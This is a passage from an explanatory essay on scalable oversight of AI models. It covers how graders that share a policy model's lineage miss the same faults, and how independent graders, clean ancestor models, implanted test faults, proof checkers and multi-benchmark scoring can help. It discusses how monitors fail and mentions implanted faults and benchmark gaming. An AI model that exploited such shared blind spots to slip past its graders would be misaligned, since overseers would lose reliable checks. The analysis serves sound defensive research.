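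Debate is less promising when both copies lack the same fact or have the same blind spot. The opponent can argue against the answer, but it can't produce evidence it doesn't have. It may also invent a convincing objection to a correct answer, and someone who can't follow the work may not be able to tell that objection from a sound one.

### Graders with different errors

A weaker grader can be valuable if it makes different errors. Suppose the closely related grader checks 1,000 answers from the 90%-accurate policy and accepts 882 right answers and 60 wrong ones. A second grader then checks the accepted answers. It is 70% accurate at solving the problems, but its errors are unrelated to those of the other two models, so it accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects about 265 of the 882 right answers and 54 of the 60 wrong ones.

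If people can examine the 319 disputed answers, they will find nearly all the errors that the first grader missed. If they can't, the developer can withhold every disputed answer. This reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 6.4% to about 1%, but it also discards 30% of the right answers that the first grader accepted.

Real graders are less independent than this. If the second grader accepted 40% of the wrong answers that had passed the first, 3.7% of the remaining answers would be wrong. The benefit also disappears if the weaker grader can't follow the work at all, since its objections would then be random. Zhou's comparison of graders from different families suggests that choosing a grader from a different developer doesn't make up for low accuracy.

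For faults like the implanted fixations, the most useful independent grader might be an older version of the same model, from before the fault appeared. Fornasiere and colleagues' clean oracle is essentially such a version. They point out that a clean ancestor may not exist if the fault emerged in pretraining or spread gradually through post-training, and that it may be hard to tell when the fault began. If a fault hasn't been discovered yet, nobody can be sure that an older version lacks it.

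A developer can at least test the grader under realistic conditions. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend reporting how well an oracle works when it is built on the model under study, because the usual tests start from a clean model and so avoid the problem. Similarly, if a grader shares the policy's base model, a developer could implant a known fault in that base model, build both the policy and the grader from it, and check whether the grader still reports the fault. Implanting the fault only in the policy will make the grader look better than it is.

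### Tests, tools and proofs

A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion avoids the problem of common lineage. A calculator doesn't share a language model's mistakes in arithmetic, and a program that checks formal proofs accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

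Tests are less conclusive because they measure only part of what people want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that when agents improved a model on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. They therefore used several benchmarks for each fault and scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. They also prevented the agents from accessing the data for a further benchmark.

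Some of these benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers, so their scores can reintroduce the same lineage problem without making it obvious. A developer who relies on such a benchmark needs to know which model did the grading.
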